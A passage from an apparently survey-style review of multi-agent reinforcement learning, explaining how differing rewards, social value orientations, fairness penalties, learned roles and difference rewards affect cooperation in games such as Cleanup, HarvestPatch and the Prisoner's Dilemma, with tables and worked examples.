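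Flexibility helped the pair that scored 0.12, raising its score to 0.69 when the second agent accepted either principle and to 0.91 when the first did. But a flexible agent can be exploited, because it ends up following whatever principle an inflexible partner insists on. If player 2 always chooses Stravinsky, player 1 gets 2 by also choosing Stravinsky and 0 otherwise. A developer therefore has a reason to build an inflexible agent, and if both developers do, their agents may get nothing.

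These experiments probably understate the difficulty because the agents knew each other's rewards and chose from at most two principles. They may also overstate it, because some agents trained to maximise the total reward in the concert game learned to choose Stravinsky anyway, and Stastny and colleagues discarded those runs. The remaining agents therefore followed their principles more consistently than training alone would have made them.

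### Objectives that pull in different directions

Agents with different objectives may also work on the same thing and partly undo each other's changes. Cosentino, Shekkizhar and Earle (2025), in *Convergence Dynamics of Agent-to-Agent Interactions with Misaligned Objectives*, analyse a simple case. Two agents, W and U, take turns adjusting a shared estimate, which is a list of numbers. W tries to move it to a target w*, and U to a target u*. Their updates are

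wₜ₊₁ = uₜ − ηS_W(uₜ − w*),
uₜ₊₁ = wₜ₊₁ − ηS_U(wₜ₊₁ − u*).

Here wₜ and uₜ are the estimates after each agent's turn, and η is the step size. The matrices S_W and S_U describe how strongly each agent pulls in each direction, which depends on the examples in its prompt.

Each agent performs linear regression, fitting a weighted sum to examples. The agents are very small transformers, the type of neural network behind large language models, trained to take steps like these. The analysis assumes that the targets stay fixed, the steps are very small, the estimate eventually settles, and at least one agent pulls in every direction.

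When the estimate is a single number, it settles at a weighted average of the two agents' targets. Suppose W wants the number to be 0, U wants it to be 10, and W pulls three times as hard. The estimate settles at 2.5, leaving W with an error of 2.5 and U with 7.5. In general, U's squared error is ΔᵀS_W S⁻²S_W Δ, where Δ = u* − w* and S = S_W + S_U. Replacing both S_W factors with S_U gives W's squared error. Each agent's error is largest where the targets are far apart and the other agent pulls harder.

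Cosentino and colleagues then examine how the error depends on the angle between the two targets, treated as arrows from zero. If the arrows are equally long and both agents pull equally hard in all directions, each agent's error is the arrow's length times sin(θ/2), where θ is the angle. This is about 5 per cent of the length at 6°, 71 per cent at 90° and nearly 100 per cent at 174°. They conclude more generally that errors, measured relative to the lengths of the arrows, do not fall as the angle grows. In 1,000 simulated interactions, larger angles went with larger errors.

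The paper's formulas establish this only for upper and lower bounds on the error. The error itself can fall as the angle grows if the agents pull harder in some directions than in others. Suppose the estimate has two numbers, and W pulls nine times as hard as U on the first while U pulls nine times as hard as W on the second. U's target is (0, 1). If W's target is (1, 0), the angle is 90° and both agents' errors are about 0.91. If W's target is (0, −1), the angle is 180° but U's error is only 0.2, because the agents now disagree only about the second number, which U largely controls. W's error rises to 1.8.

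The errors arise because the two agents' targets are incompatible, and better coordination would not remove them. When the steps are very small, the estimate settles at the point that minimises the sum of the agents' regression losses, and a single controller minimising that sum would choose the same point.

An agent can lose completely, with its partner reaching the partner's own target exactly, if it doesn't pull at all in the direction in which their targets differ. Cosentino and colleagues show how an attacker could design a prompt to cause this, and they report results consistent with their theory from GPT-5-mini on the same kind of regression task. Agents that edit a document or negotiate a price may behave differently.

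### Unequal stakes and fairness

One way to make selfish agents cooperate is to penalise them for unequal rewards. This can go wrong when agents have different amounts to gain, because equal behaviour no longer produces equal rewards.

In an example from Demir and colleagues, one of two prisoners will serve five extra years whatever happens because of a previous conviction. If that prisoner defects and the other cooperates, the defector serves five years and the cooperator serves three. Judging by the sentences alone, the defector seems to be the one treated unfairly.

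Demir and colleagues tested two existing fairness methods in games with unequal agents. The first, *inequity aversion*, subtracts one penalty from an agent's reward when it earns less than others and another when it earns more. The second, social value orientation with a target of 45°, penalises an agent unless its recent rewards equal the average of the others'.

In Coins, a version of the Coin Game, a low-reward agent earns 0.5 for each coin and a high-reward agent earns 1.5. When an agent takes the other's coin, the coin's owner loses 1 if it is the low-reward agent and 3 if it is the high-reward agent. If both agents collect only their own coins, at the same rate, the high-reward agent earns three times as much as the low-reward agent. The low-reward agent then observes an angle of about 72° and the high-reward agent about 18°. Both are about 27° from the target, so they receive a penalty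 even though they are cooperating perfectly. The low-reward agent could narrow the gap by taking its partner's coins.

Demir and colleagues made three changes to the fairness methods:

- They compared each agent's recent reward with the highest and lowest values that the agent itself had received, giving a number between 0 and 1. In the prisoners' example, this gives both prisoners 0.67 if they cooperate. If one defects alone, the defector gets 1 and the other gets 0.
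- They gave each type of agent its own weight for the fairness penalty, so that agents with more influence could face larger penalties.
- They let agents learn about others' rewards only from agents they could see, which could also pass on what they had learned earlier.

Without a fairness method, the agents in Coins took coins of either colour and earned about zero on average, because their gains and losses cancelled out. Inequity aversion produced some cooperation, but the high-reward agent in particular kept taking the other agent's coins. With the corrected version of inequity aversion, both agents learned to collect only their own coins. The corrected form of social value orientation also outperformed the original.

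The original methods had stranger effects in Harvest, where ten agents pick apples that grow back more slowly when few are left nearby. Agents can also zap each other, which removes the target for 25 steps. Half the agents earned 0.5 per apple and half earned 1.5. With inequity aversion, the low-reward agents stopped moving, apparently because they were penalized so heavily for falling behind, and the high-reward agents took the apples. With social value orientation, both types zapped equally often, but the high-reward agents spent more time out of the game, which suggests that the low-reward agents were targeting them to reduce the gap in rewards. The corrected version removed the difference in time spent out of the game.

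Demir and colleagues also ran versions with equal rewards but unequal abilities, such as a wider zap. The corrected methods again led to more cooperation. Each result comes from ten training runs. The experiments always applied all three changes together, so it is unclear how much each one contributed. The weights could account for some of the improvement, because in Coins they multiplied the inequity penalty by 4 for the low-reward agent and by 12 for the high-reward agent. However, the first change also altered the size of the gaps being penalised.

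The correction also assumes that outcomes are fair when agents are equally close to their own best results. An agent that can get at most 0.5 per apple can therefore count as equal to one that gets 1.5. This helps distinguish low rewards per apple from mistreatment, but someone who cares about how much reward each agent gets could reasonably object.

### Conformists, rebels and stubborn agents

In larger groups, whether differences cause trouble can depend on who interacts with whom. *Network games with heterogeneous players* (Cao, Sánchez and Zhang, 2026) studies networks in which each player chooses one of two actions and plays it against all its neighbours, and payoffs can differ between players. The paper proves that any such game can be converted into an equivalent one with three types of player. Conformists copy the majority of their neighbours, rebels do the opposite, and stubborn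 agents always choose the same action. The conversion adds stubborn neighbours to account for players that need more or less than a majority to switch actions.

Conformists and rebels can keep each other from settling on an action. Suppose a rebel has three neighbours: a conformist with no other neighbours, and two stubborn agents that always choose opposite actions. The stubborn agents cancel out, so the rebel does the opposite of the conformist. The conformist then copies the rebel, the rebel switches again, and so on forever. A large, sparse random network with all the types scattered at random almost certainly contains a group like this, so it has no equilibrium in which every agent sticks to one action. If no conformist is connected to a rebel, such an equilibrium always exists.

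Cao and colleagues apply this to a Prisoner's Dilemma. Cooperating lowers a player's payoff by 1 per neighbour and raises each neighbour's payoff by b. Player i also values a neighbour's payoff at αᵢ times its own, and gains from making the same choice as its friends or a different choice from its enemies. Apart from these gains, cooperating is worth αᵢb − 1 per neighbour to player i. Players with a high enough αᵢ always cooperate, and those with a low enough αᵢ always defect. Players in between can be conformists if they have mostly friends, or rebels if they have mostly enemies.

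Stubborn defectors never cooperate, so the share of players that cooperate can't exceed the combined share of conformists, rebels and stubborn cooperators. Cooperation reaches this limit only if every conformist has enough neighbours who cooperate and every rebel has mostly neighbours who defect.

Cao and colleagues tested their method on friendship networks from 13 Spanish schools, with b = 2. They estimated each student's altruism from three questions about sharing money. Only three of the schools had both conformists and rebels.

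| School | Students | Stubborn defectors | Upper bound on cooperation | Cooperation in simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 223 | 48 | 78.5% | 77.6% |
| 2 | 208 | 35 | 83.2% | 77.0% |
| 3 | 319 | 62 | 80.6% | 75.4% |

The students answered the questions and rated their relationships but did not play the game, so the simulations show what people with these preferences would do if the model were right. They provide little evidence about rebels, as there were only four across the three schools. Cooperation was limited mostly by students whose answers gave them an altruism score of 0. Increasing b would not make them cooperate, because αᵢb would stay at 0.

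### When rewards differ but learning still settles

The endless cycle between a conformist and a rebel can't happen in a *potential game*, a class of games that Dov Monderer and Lloyd Shapley defined in 1996. Agents in such a game may have very different rewards. But there is a single function Φ of their joint action, called the potential, that tracks the effect of every change by one agent. If agent i switches from aᵢ to aᵢ′ while the others' actions a₋ᵢ stay the same, then

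Rᵢ(aᵢ′, a₋ᵢ) − Rᵢ(aᵢ, a₋ᵢ) = Φ(aᵢ′, a₋ᵢ) − Φ(aᵢ, a₋ᵢ).

Whenever an agent improves its own reward, Φ rises by the same amount. If there are finitely many joint actions, Φ can't rise forever, so agents that take turns improving their own rewards must reach a Nash equilibrium. They don't need to know Φ or each other's rewards. Cao and colleagues use this argument in part of their proof, where they show that a network of only rebels and stubborn agents is a potential game.

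As an example of congestion, suppose three robots each choose between a short aisle and a long one. The long aisle always takes 7 minutes. The short aisle takes 2 minutes for one robot, 4 minutes each for two and 6 minutes each for three. Each robot's reward is minus its own travel time. Φ is the sum of the rewards that each robot would get on entering if the robots entered the aisles one by one.

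| Robots in short aisle | Reward in short aisle | Reward in long aisle | Φ | Collective return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | −7 | −21 | −21 |
| 1 | −2 | −7 | −16 | −16 |
| 2 | −4 | −7 | −13 | −15 |
| 3 | −6 | – | −12 | −18 |

If all three robots start in the long aisle, the first to switch improves its reward from −7 to −2, and Φ also rises by 5. The second gains 3 and the third gains 1, and Φ rises by the same amounts. After that, no robot can gain by switching back. The robots' rewards differ at two of the steps, but simple trial and error still leads them to an equilibrium.

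The equilibrium isn't the best outcome for the group, though. By switching, the third robot saves itself 1 minute but delays each of the others by 2, so the collective return falls from −15 to −18. The Prisoner's Dilemma is also a potential game. With the payoffs used earlier, Φ can be 0 when both cooperate, 2 when one defects and 3 when both defect. Learning quickly settles on mutual defection. A potential rules out endless cycles, but one agent can still gain by making another worse off.

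Making the robots' rewards more different can even help. Suppose one robot has a charging point along the long aisle, which saves it 2 minutes whenever it goes that way and raises its reward there from −7 to −5. The game still has a potential, because this bonus depends only on the robot's own choice and can be added to Φ. That robot now prefers the long aisle to sharing the short aisle with both others, where it would earn −6. The other two use the short aisle and earn −4 each. The collective return is −13, the best available. Even without counting the 2 minutes saved, it would be −15, compared with −18 when all three robots had the same preferences.

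## Does a mix of selfish and altruistic agents cooperate better than a uniform group?

A mixed group can do better than a uniform one when a task needs agents to take different roles, because different rewards give agents reasons to choose different roles. When all agents should do the same thing, adding selfish agents can lower the group's return. Two small games illustrate these cases.

### One selfish agent and one altruist

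In the Provide/Take game, providing lowers an agent's payoff by 1 and gives its partner 3, but only if the partner takes. A selfish agent always takes, because taking earns 3 instead of −1 against a provider and 0 instead of −1 against a taker. An altruist that counts only its partner's payoff should provide if there is any chance that the partner will take, because a partner that provides gets −1 whatever the altruist does.

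| Pair | Joint action | Payoffs | Collective return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two selfish agents | Take / Take | 0, 0 | 0 |
| Two altruists | Provide / Provide | −1, −1 | −2 |
| An altruist and a selfish agent | Provide / Take | −1, 3 | 2 |

The altruists do worst because each cooks a dinner and neither eats. They could also settle into one providing and one taking, but the taker would have no reason to keep taking. If it thought its partner might take even occasionally, it would go back to providing.

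The mixed pair avoids this difficulty because the difference in rewards breaks the symmetry between the agents. They don't need a message, a convention or luck to end up in different roles. Each agent also gets an effective reward of 3, the highest it can get under its own reward function, but their environment payoffs are very unequal.

McKee and colleagues point out that Harold Kelley and John Thibaut described this pattern in 1978. In a number of games, if one person acts for the other's benefit, the other does better by pursuing their own payoff than by being equally generous.

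The mixed pair is more altruistic than the selfish pair and less altruistic than the altruistic pair, so a fairer comparison holds average altruism constant. One selfish agent and one altruist put an average weight of ½ on each other's payoff. As the earlier calculation showed, two agents that both have a weight of ½ earn at most 2/3 if they run the same policy and choose independently, and no other shared weight can raise this. But if they learn to take different roles, they earn 2, like the mixed pair.

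The Prisoner's Dilemma reverses the result. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, an altruist cooperates and earns 0 while a selfish partner defects and earns 5, for a total of 5. Two agents with a weight of ½ both cooperate and earn 6 between them, as do two altruists. The total is highest when both agents cooperate, so the selfish agent's defection lowers it.

### Mixed populations in Cleanup and HarvestPatch

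McKee and colleagues ran the founding experiment on mixed populations in 2020. They gave each agent a target social value orientation, an angle from 0° (selfish) to 90° (altruistic), and penalized the agent for deviating from it.

The agents played two games in groups of five, in episodes of 1,000 steps. In HarvestPatch, an apple regrows only if another apple remains close by, so eating the last apple in a patch destroys the patch. The group does well if everyone leaves those last apples alone. In Cleanup, some agents have to clean the river for no reward while others pick apples, although they can take turns. In both games, an agent can also zap another, which reduces the target's reward by 50 and the attacker's by 1.

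Each population had 30 agents, and the experimenters drew five of them for each episode. For each game, they trained 12 uniform populations, four at each of 0°, 45° and 90°. They also trained 80 mixed populations, whose orientations came from normal distributions with means from 15° to 75° and standard deviations from 5.6° to 11.3°. The table gives the average results at the end of training.

| Population | Mean orientation | HarvestPatch: collective return | HarvestPatch: equality | Cleanup: collective return | Cleanup: equality |
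|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 0° | 588 | 0.90 | −10 | 0.16 |
| Uniform | 45° | 666 | 0.97 | 1 | 0.54 |
| Uniform | 90° | 1,553 | 0.29 | 564 | 0.41 |
| Mixed | 15° | 553 | 0.90 | 0 | 0.34 |
| Mixed | 30° | 659 | 0.94 | 2 | 0.40 |
| Mixed | 45° | 764 | 0.95 | 6 | 0.38 |
| Mixed | 60° | 861 | 0.91 | 319 | 0.64 |
| Mixed | 75° | 1,168 | 0.76 | 1,939 | 0.87 |

In HarvestPatch, the uniform altruists had the highest collective return, but most of it went to a few agents. An altruist with a 90° target gets closest to it by earning nothing while the others earn something. If all five agents did this, nobody would earn anything. In practice, most worked for the others' benefit and a few collected the apples. McKee and colleagues compare this to the lazy-agent problem.

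Collective return does not reflect this inequality, so they also compared median returns. Mixed populations had a higher average median return than uniform ones, at 27.8 versus 15.8 in HarvestPatch and 14.4 versus 4.2 in Cleanup. Both differences were statistically significant.

These averages combine populations with very different degrees of altruism. The best mixed populations had a mean orientation of 75°, and no uniform population had an orientation between 45° and 90°. Uniform populations at 0° and 45° were too selfish to keep the river clean, while in those at 90° rewards became concentrated among a few agents. A uniform population of 30 agents with a target of 75° might have avoided both problems, but McKee and colleagues did not train one.

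Uniform and mixed populations have the same average altruism only at 45°. At that angle, the mixed populations earned 764 in HarvestPatch (standard deviation 236) and the uniform ones earned 666 (standard deviation 52). In Cleanup, both earned almost nothing: 6 for the mixed populations (standard deviation 7) and 1 for the uniform ones (standard deviation 2). These differences are small compared with this variation, and equality was slightly lower in the mixed populations in both games. Much of the apparent benefit of diversity could therefore come from having the right average amount of altruism.

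Comparisons among the mixed populations give some evidence that diversity itself helps. In HarvestPatch, populations with a wider spread of orientations had a slightly higher median return when their mean orientation was high. The corresponding effect was not statistically significant in Cleanup, where different roles should matter more.

The most successful mixed populations also contained few selfish agents, and mostly combined strong altruists with very strong altruists. With a mean orientation of 75° and the widest spread, fewer than 1 agent in 200 would fall below 45°.

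McKee and colleagues set the weight on the orientation penalty to the value that gave uniform altruists the highest collective return in tests. This favoured the uniform altruists, but the mixed populations with a mean of 75° still earned more than three times as much in Cleanup.

They then examined individual agents in one successful population from each game, where orientations had a mean of 75° and a standard deviation of 7.5°. In HarvestPatch, agents with higher orientations were more likely to leave the last apple in a patch and kept further away from other agents. In Cleanup, such agents removed more pollution and went to the river while they could still see apples to pick. Small differences in orientation therefore led to different behaviour. Without the same measurements for a uniform population at 75°, it is hard to say how much these differences helped the group.

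### Learning from varied partners

A mixed population might also be useful as a training ground, because an agent that has met both cooperators and defectors may learn to respond to each. Udari Madhushani and colleagues tested this in *Heterogeneous Social Value Orientation Leads to Meaningful Diversity in Sequential Social Dilemmas*. Their agents maximise

r cos θ + r̄ sin θ,

where r is the agent's own reward, r̄ is the average of the others' rewards and θ is its orientation. At 60° the others' average counts about 1.7 times as much as the agent's own reward, and at 90° its own reward doesn't count at all. A negative angle makes an agent slightly spiteful.

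They trained four agents with orientations of −15°, 0°, 60° and 75° in versions of the Stag Hunt, Chicken and the Prisoner's Dilemma in which agents walk around collecting tokens that represent cooperation or defection. A fourth game had five agents and mushrooms that benefited the eater, everyone, or only the others. Agents with different orientations behaved differently in all four games, while groups of selfish agents behaved very similarly.

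They then froze these agents and trained a selfish newcomer against them, and trained another newcomer against a group of selfish agents. They tested both newcomers with unfamiliar partners, including some that always cooperated, always defected or played tit-for-tat. The scores below are averages over these tests, where the worst agent in each test gets 0 and the best gets 1.

| Game | Trained with mixed orientations | Trained with selfish agents |
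|---|---|---|
| Stag Hunt | 0.876 | 0.856 |
| Chicken | 0.696 | 0.745 |
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 0.738 | 0.777 |
| Mushrooms | 0.619 | 0.612 |

In the Stag Hunt, the newcomer from the mixed group tended to cooperate with cooperators and defect against defectors, whereas the one from the selfish group always defected. Training with varied partners should teach this flexibility, but the scores differed by only 0.02, based on three training runs.

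The formula explains why the method failed in the Prisoner's Dilemma. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, cooperating is dominant for agents with orientations between about 34° and 90°, and defecting is dominant at 0° and −15°. Each of the four training partners therefore always cooperated or always defected, whatever the newcomer did. The newcomer's best reply to each was to defect, so it never learned to keep a tit-for-tat partner cooperating.

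The study also tried a training method that adds earlier, less skilled versions of each partner. With this method, newcomers trained with selfish agents scored higher in all four games. Varied rewards produced varied behaviour, but this rarely helped a selfish newcomer. The tests did not measure whether the mixed groups themselves earned more.

### When agents choose their partners

The experimenters chose each agent's partners in these experiments. If agents can choose their own partners, selfish agents might look for altruists to exploit, or everyone might avoid the defectors. *Dynamics of Moral Behavior in Heterogeneous Populations of Learning Agents* (Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi, 2024) studied populations of 16 agents that chose partners for a Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0. Before choosing, each agent saw what all the others had done in their last game.

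The agents had nine different reward functions. Selfish agents maximised their own payoffs. The four pro-social types were:

- *Utilitarian* agents, which received the sum of both players' payoffs.
- *Kind* agents, which received 5 whenever they cooperated.
- *Rule-following* agents, which lost 5 if they defected against a partner whose last action was to cooperate.
- *Equality* agents, which received 1 minus the gap between the two payoffs divided by their sum.

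Each of the other four types had a reward that reversed one of these. For example, a malicious agent might gain by defecting against cooperators. Every population had eight agents of one type and one agent of each other type. The study trained each of the nine resulting populations 20 times, for 30,000 episodes each time.

Populations with a utilitarian or kind majority cooperated most, at around 70 per cent by the end. Eleven of the 16 agents in each had a pro-social reward, so this is roughly the rate we would expect if only those agents cooperated. Populations with a rule-following majority also had eleven pro-social agents, but their overall cooperation rate was only about 60 per cent, even though the rule-followers themselves cooperated almost all the time.

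The cause was the rule-followers' choice of partners. A rule-follower risks a penalty only when its partner has just cooperated, so it can avoid the risk by choosing a partner that has just defected. The rule-followers learned to do this and then cooperated with agents that exploited them. They earned the lowest game payoffs of any type, although their effective rewards were often high. The most hostile agents did especially well in this population.

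Equality agents never learned to cooperate consistently, because mutual defection gives them the same reward as mutual cooperation. Yet the selfish agent in their population cooperated unusually often, about 40 per cent of the time, compared with about 10 per cent in a population with a utilitarian majority. Tennant and colleagues attribute the higher figure to the equality agents' own cooperation rate of about 40 per cent, but they do not test this explanation.

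None of the populations contained only one type, so the study cannot show that mixing types helps. It does show that diversity alone does not determine how much agents cooperate. All nine populations had the same number of types in the same proportions, but cooperation varied widely depending on which type was in the majority.

### Learning a fixed number of roles

Instead of choosing each agent's degree of altruism, a designer can let the agents learn it. Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Roles with Emergent Social Value Orientations*, developed a method called RESVO, in which agents learn how much of their rewards to share with one another. Agent j's effective reward is

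w₁ⱼr₁ + w₂ⱼr₂ + … + wₙⱼrₙ,

where rᵢ is agent i's environment reward and wᵢⱼ is the share that agent i passes to agent j. Each share lies between 0 and 1, but an agent's shares do not have to add up to 1. An apple worth 1 can therefore count fully towards the effective rewards of both the picker and the cleaner who made it possible.

The method alternates between two steps. First, the agents update their policies to increase their effective rewards. Then each agent adjusts its shares to increase its own environment reward, accounting for how sharing has changed what the others learned. For example, a picker can benefit from giving part of its reward to a cleaner, because more cleaning leads to more apples.

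The shares form a matrix, and a penalty keeps it close to a matrix of rank k, which the designer chooses. The rank is the number of independent sharing patterns in the matrix, which Li and colleagues treat as the number of roles. Each agent's policy also takes as input the shares that the agent receives. Another term in the training objective ties these shares to the agent's behaviour over time, so that roles don't change from moment to moment.

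Li and colleagues tested the method in three games. In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, where both agents should cooperate, they set k to 1 and the agents learned to cooperate reliably. In Escape Room, two of three agents had to pull a lever so that the third could leave through a door and receive a reward of 10, and each move reduced an agent's reward by 1. With k = 2, the agents settled into fixed roles. Two competing methods needed about four times as much experience, and a third method never found the best arrangement.

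Early in training in Escape Room, the agents that pulled the lever gave rewards to the agent at the door, although one might expect the door agent to compensate them. Li and colleagues suggest that this settled the door-opener's role first, which then made the other roles clear. Once the roles were stable, the agents almost stopped sharing rewards.

In the hardest test, Cleanup with ten agents, RESVO earned about twice as much reward as LIO, a method in which agents learn to give one another incentives. LIO's agents also divided the work, but they kept changing roles, which made it harder for several cleaners to coordinate.

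Varying k gives the most direct evidence that the agents needed different orientations. With k = 1, the ten agents learned similar orientations and performed poorly. They did best around k = 2, the number of jobs in the game, and also did well with 3 or 4. With k = 9, their orientations looked random and performance fell again. The algorithm and the game stayed the same, but the agents' overall generosity could also have changed with k.

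These results suggest that a group benefits from having about as many kinds of reward as it has jobs to fill. Someone still has to specify the number of jobs for the method. With fixed roles, the same agents also keep doing the unrewarded work. In Escape Room, the two agents at the lever lose reward every time and the third collects the prize. Li and colleagues acknowledge that this may be unfair, and that changing roles could work better in tasks whose demands change.

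### Some self-interest in every agent

A group can also combine selfishness and altruism within each agent. Radke, Larson and Brecht (2023), in *The Importance of Credo in Multiagent Learning*, place agents in teams within a larger population. Each agent's *credo* sets how much it cares about itself, its team and the whole population. Its effective reward is

ψ × own reward + φ × team average + ω × population average,

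where the three weights add up to 1. If ω = 1, all agents have identical rewards. With any other credo, agents can value the same outcome differently, even though they all use the same weights. The weights stay fixed during training, although David Radke and Kyle Tilbury later built agents that tune their own.

The experiments in Cleanup had six agents in three teams of two. They covered 21 credos, which are combinations of weights on an agent's own reward, its team's reward and the population average, with eight runs of each. Full common interest (ω = 1) gave an average reward of 230.3 per agent. Agents that put 0.2 on their own reward and 0.8 on the population average got 305.5, or 33 per cent more, and those that put the 0.8 on their team instead got 299.4, or 30 per cent more. Three other credos with a high weight on the team also beat full common interest by at least 30 per cent. Credos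 redistribute rewards without adding to the total, so the higher averages mean that the agents picked more apples.

Fully selfish agents did worst. Agents with identical rewards did much better, but four of them cleaned and only two picked apples. The cleaners received a share of what the pickers earned, so they had little reason to try picking. When each agent gave some extra weight to its own reward, two of the cleaners became pickers, and the remaining two were enough to keep the apples growing.

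When agents cared mainly about their teams, two teams each learned to provide one cleaner and one picker, while both members of the third team picked. This arrangement was sensitive to how much weight agents gave their own reward and their team's. With weights of 0.4 and 0.6, respectively, only one team divided the work properly, and the average reward fell to 249.8.

The description of who did what comes from single runs that the paper presents as typical. In those runs, four pickers collected about 600 apples each, which would average about 400 across all six agents. The reported averages are around 300, so other runs probably went less well.

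The improvement did not appear in every setting. Radke, Larson and Brecht also tested 25 agents in five teams in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. There, agents with identical rewards learned to cooperate with everyone, which is the best possible outcome, so self-interest could not improve on it. When cooperating required giving up little reward, agents that shared rewards only within their teams mostly cooperated with outsiders too, even though this slightly lowered their team's reward. The paper suggests that less variable rewards and the strong benefits of cooperating with teammates encouraged cooperation in general.

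The gain in Cleanup therefore seems to come from avoiding a learning failure that occurs when all agents share the same rewards. In principle, six agents with identical rewards could divide the labour the same way and earn just as much. Radke and colleagues suspect that credit assignment becomes harder when the whole population shares rewards.

These results also bear on the uniform populations that McKee and colleagues did not test. With six agents, a credo of 0.2 for oneself and 0.8 for the population puts a total weight of 1/3 on the agent's own reward and 2/3 on the average of the others. That is a social value orientation of about 63°, compared with about 79° for full common interest. The agents all had the same orientation, and they did better as a group at 63° than at 79°. A uniform group can evidently do well somewhere between 45° and 90°, although the two experiments used different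 effective reward calculations and learning methods.

Radke, Larson and Brecht report that their best credos also gave high equality, but they measured equality after agents had shared their rewards. The rewards agents get from the environment are still as unequal as the division of labour, because the cleaners pick few apples or none. Equality after sharing matters if agents actually transfer what they earn, but the pickers keep the apples if sharing exists only in the training signal.

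### Cooperation without seeing others' rewards

Most of these methods assume that an agent can observe the other agents' rewards, but cars from different manufacturers, for example, may have no reason to reveal theirs. Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose (2026), in *Self-Referenced Social Preferences*, tested whether agents can do without this information.

Each agent learns a model that predicts its own reward from what it observes and does. It then applies this model to another agent's observations and actions to estimate what it would have earned in the other's place. The agent keeps a running total of these estimates for every other agent and uses the totals in its social preferences. These preferences include inequity aversion and simple benevolence, where an agent gains when the others' average rises.

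Some versions also estimate future rewards. An agent that has just cleaned the river has earned nothing recently, but apples will soon grow for it to pick. Without this estimate, its neighbours would judge it to be worse off than it is.

Mohamed and colleagues tested the agents in three games, with eight runs of each selected method. In Escape Room with five agents, three must pull the lever for the other two to leave, and the best possible collective return is 10 × 2 − 3 = 17. Ordinary selfish learners earned 0. The best of the agents that used estimates of the others' rewards reached 17, as did agents that saw the true rewards.

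In Clean Up, their version of Cleanup with five agents, benevolent agents that saw true rewards collected the most apples, about 1,530 per episode. The poorest agent earned nothing, and the two poorest did 96 per cent of the cleaning. All five agents had the same social preferences, but they split into cleaners and pickers during training, much like the altruists in McKee and colleagues' experiment.

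Inequity-averse agents with estimated rewards and the look-ahead collected about 12 per cent fewer apples, but each agent took about a fifth of the apples and did about a fifth of the cleaning. A uniform group can therefore get different jobs done by having every agent do some of each. This avoids the main drawback of mixing selfish and altruistic agents, that the altruists do most of the work.

Taking turns was harder in Escape Room, where the same agents normally pulled the lever in every episode. Mohamed and colleagues gave agents a record of estimated returns from earlier episodes, so that those who had been ahead put less weight on their own gains. The agents then shared the work of pulling the lever, but they could tell only who had been ahead, not whose turn it was, and their collective return fell to about a quarter of the best possible.

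Estimated rewards worked least well in Commons Harvest, a seven-agent game like HarvestPatch. Benevolent agents using estimates earned twice as much as ordinary selfish learners, but agents that saw true rewards earned even more. The reward model was less accurate in this game, partly because the penalty of 50 for being zapped dominated what it learned. But the extra apples from using true rewards went almost entirely to one agent.

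The method still needs a lot of information. During training, each agent sees the observations and actions of all the others, and in the main experiments it can see the whole map. When Mohamed and colleagues limited each agent's view to its surroundings, benevolent agents whose estimates directly adjusted the policy update kept cooperating. Inequity-averse agents with the look-ahead stopped, though their reward estimates were just as accurate as before. They were predicting another agent's future from a small part of the map and reacting to gaps in reward that did not exist.

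In the main experiments, all agents also valued the same events equally, so an agent could use the model of its own reward to estimate the others' rewards. Mohamed and colleagues changed this in a version of Clean Up where two of the five agents valued an apple at 2 instead of 1. Agents that relied on their own values misjudged what the others earned, but they still produced about as much as agents that saw true rewards, and they divided it more evenly.

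The agents did not take the different values into account in either case when dividing the apples. Those that valued apples at 2 ate about as many as the rest, although each apple another agent passed to them would have raised the collective return by 1.

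## Can a team with one goal do better if its members have different rewards?

Giving team members different rewards can help the team get closer to its best possible score, but it cannot raise that score. Suppose a warehouse owner cares only about how many parcels a fleet of robots delivers. No set of individual rewards can make the fleet deliver more than it would under the best joint policy. In practice, robots often deliver fewer because they can't tell which of their actions helped or because they all choose the same role. The owner can try to reduce these problems by training each robot on its own reward, while still judging the fleet only by the total.

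### Rewarding each agent for what it adds

The best-known rewards of this kind are *difference rewards*, which David Wolpert and Kagan Tumer developed in work that began in the late 1990s. Agent i's difference reward is

Dᵢ = G(aᵢ, a₋ᵢ) − G(cᵢ, a₋ᵢ),

where G is the team's reward, aᵢ is the agent's action and a₋ᵢ are the other agents' actions. The action cᵢ is a fixed default, such as standing still or being absent. The agent receives the difference between what the team earned and what it would have earned if the agent had done the default.

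In the earlier example, three robots choose between a long aisle and a short one that gets slower as more robots use it. When each robot minimised its own travel time, all three used the short aisle and the collective return was −18, although −15 was possible. The table shows what robot 3 receives if the other two use the short aisle. The default is for robot 3 to be absent, in which case the other two would earn −4 each.

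| Robot 3's choice | Own reward | Team reward | Team reward without robot 3 | Difference reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short aisle | −6 | −18 | −8 | −10 |
| Long aisle | −7 | −15 | −8 | −7 |

Robot 3 would stay in the short aisle if its reward counted only its own travel time. Its difference reward also counts the 2 minutes it adds to each of the other robots' trips, so it moves to the long aisle. The other two then each get a difference reward of −6. Either would get −7 by switching, so they both stay, and the team's reward is −15.

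Difference rewards keep agents aligned with the team because the second term does not depend on agent i's action. If only agent i changes its action, Dᵢ and G change by the same amount. G is therefore a potential for the game, in the sense defined earlier, so agents that take turns improving their own difference rewards also improve the team's reward.

The subtraction also makes credit assignment easier. In the earlier example, each agent's action adds 1 or 0 to the team's total. If the default action adds 0, the difference reward equals the agent's own 1 or 0, so it doesn't vary with what teammates do. In other games, the subtraction removes only the variation that would have occurred whatever the agent did.

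Difference rewards do not remove the other obstacles to coordination. Each agent ranks its own actions as it would with the team's reward, so the 7-point outcome in the climbing game is still an equilibrium. Difference rewards also don't break symmetry. Suppose the default action is to take in the version of Provide/Take where both agents receive the sum of the payoffs. An agent then gets 2 for providing alone and −4 for providing when its partner also does. Two identical learners that both start by taking can still switch together and get −4 each.

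The designer also has to know what the team would have earned if one agent had acted differently. A simulator can calculate this for a single step, but over a long task, one different action can change everything that follows.

### Rewards that compensate for limited planning

Difference rewards leave each agent's ranking of its own actions unchanged. A designer could drop this restriction and give the agents any rewards that lead to good team results. Liu, Singh and colleagues (2014), in *Optimal Rewards for Cooperative Agents*, study this *optimal rewards problem*. They separate two uses of a reward function: evaluating behaviour and guiding it. The team's reward function R_O evaluates the team, while each agent plans using its own guidance reward function Rᵢ. As Liu, Singh and colleagues had formulated it in an earlier paper, *Optimal Rewards in Multiagent Teams*, the problem is to choose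 R₁, …, Rₙ so as to maximise

E[(1/T) Σ R_O(hₜ)],
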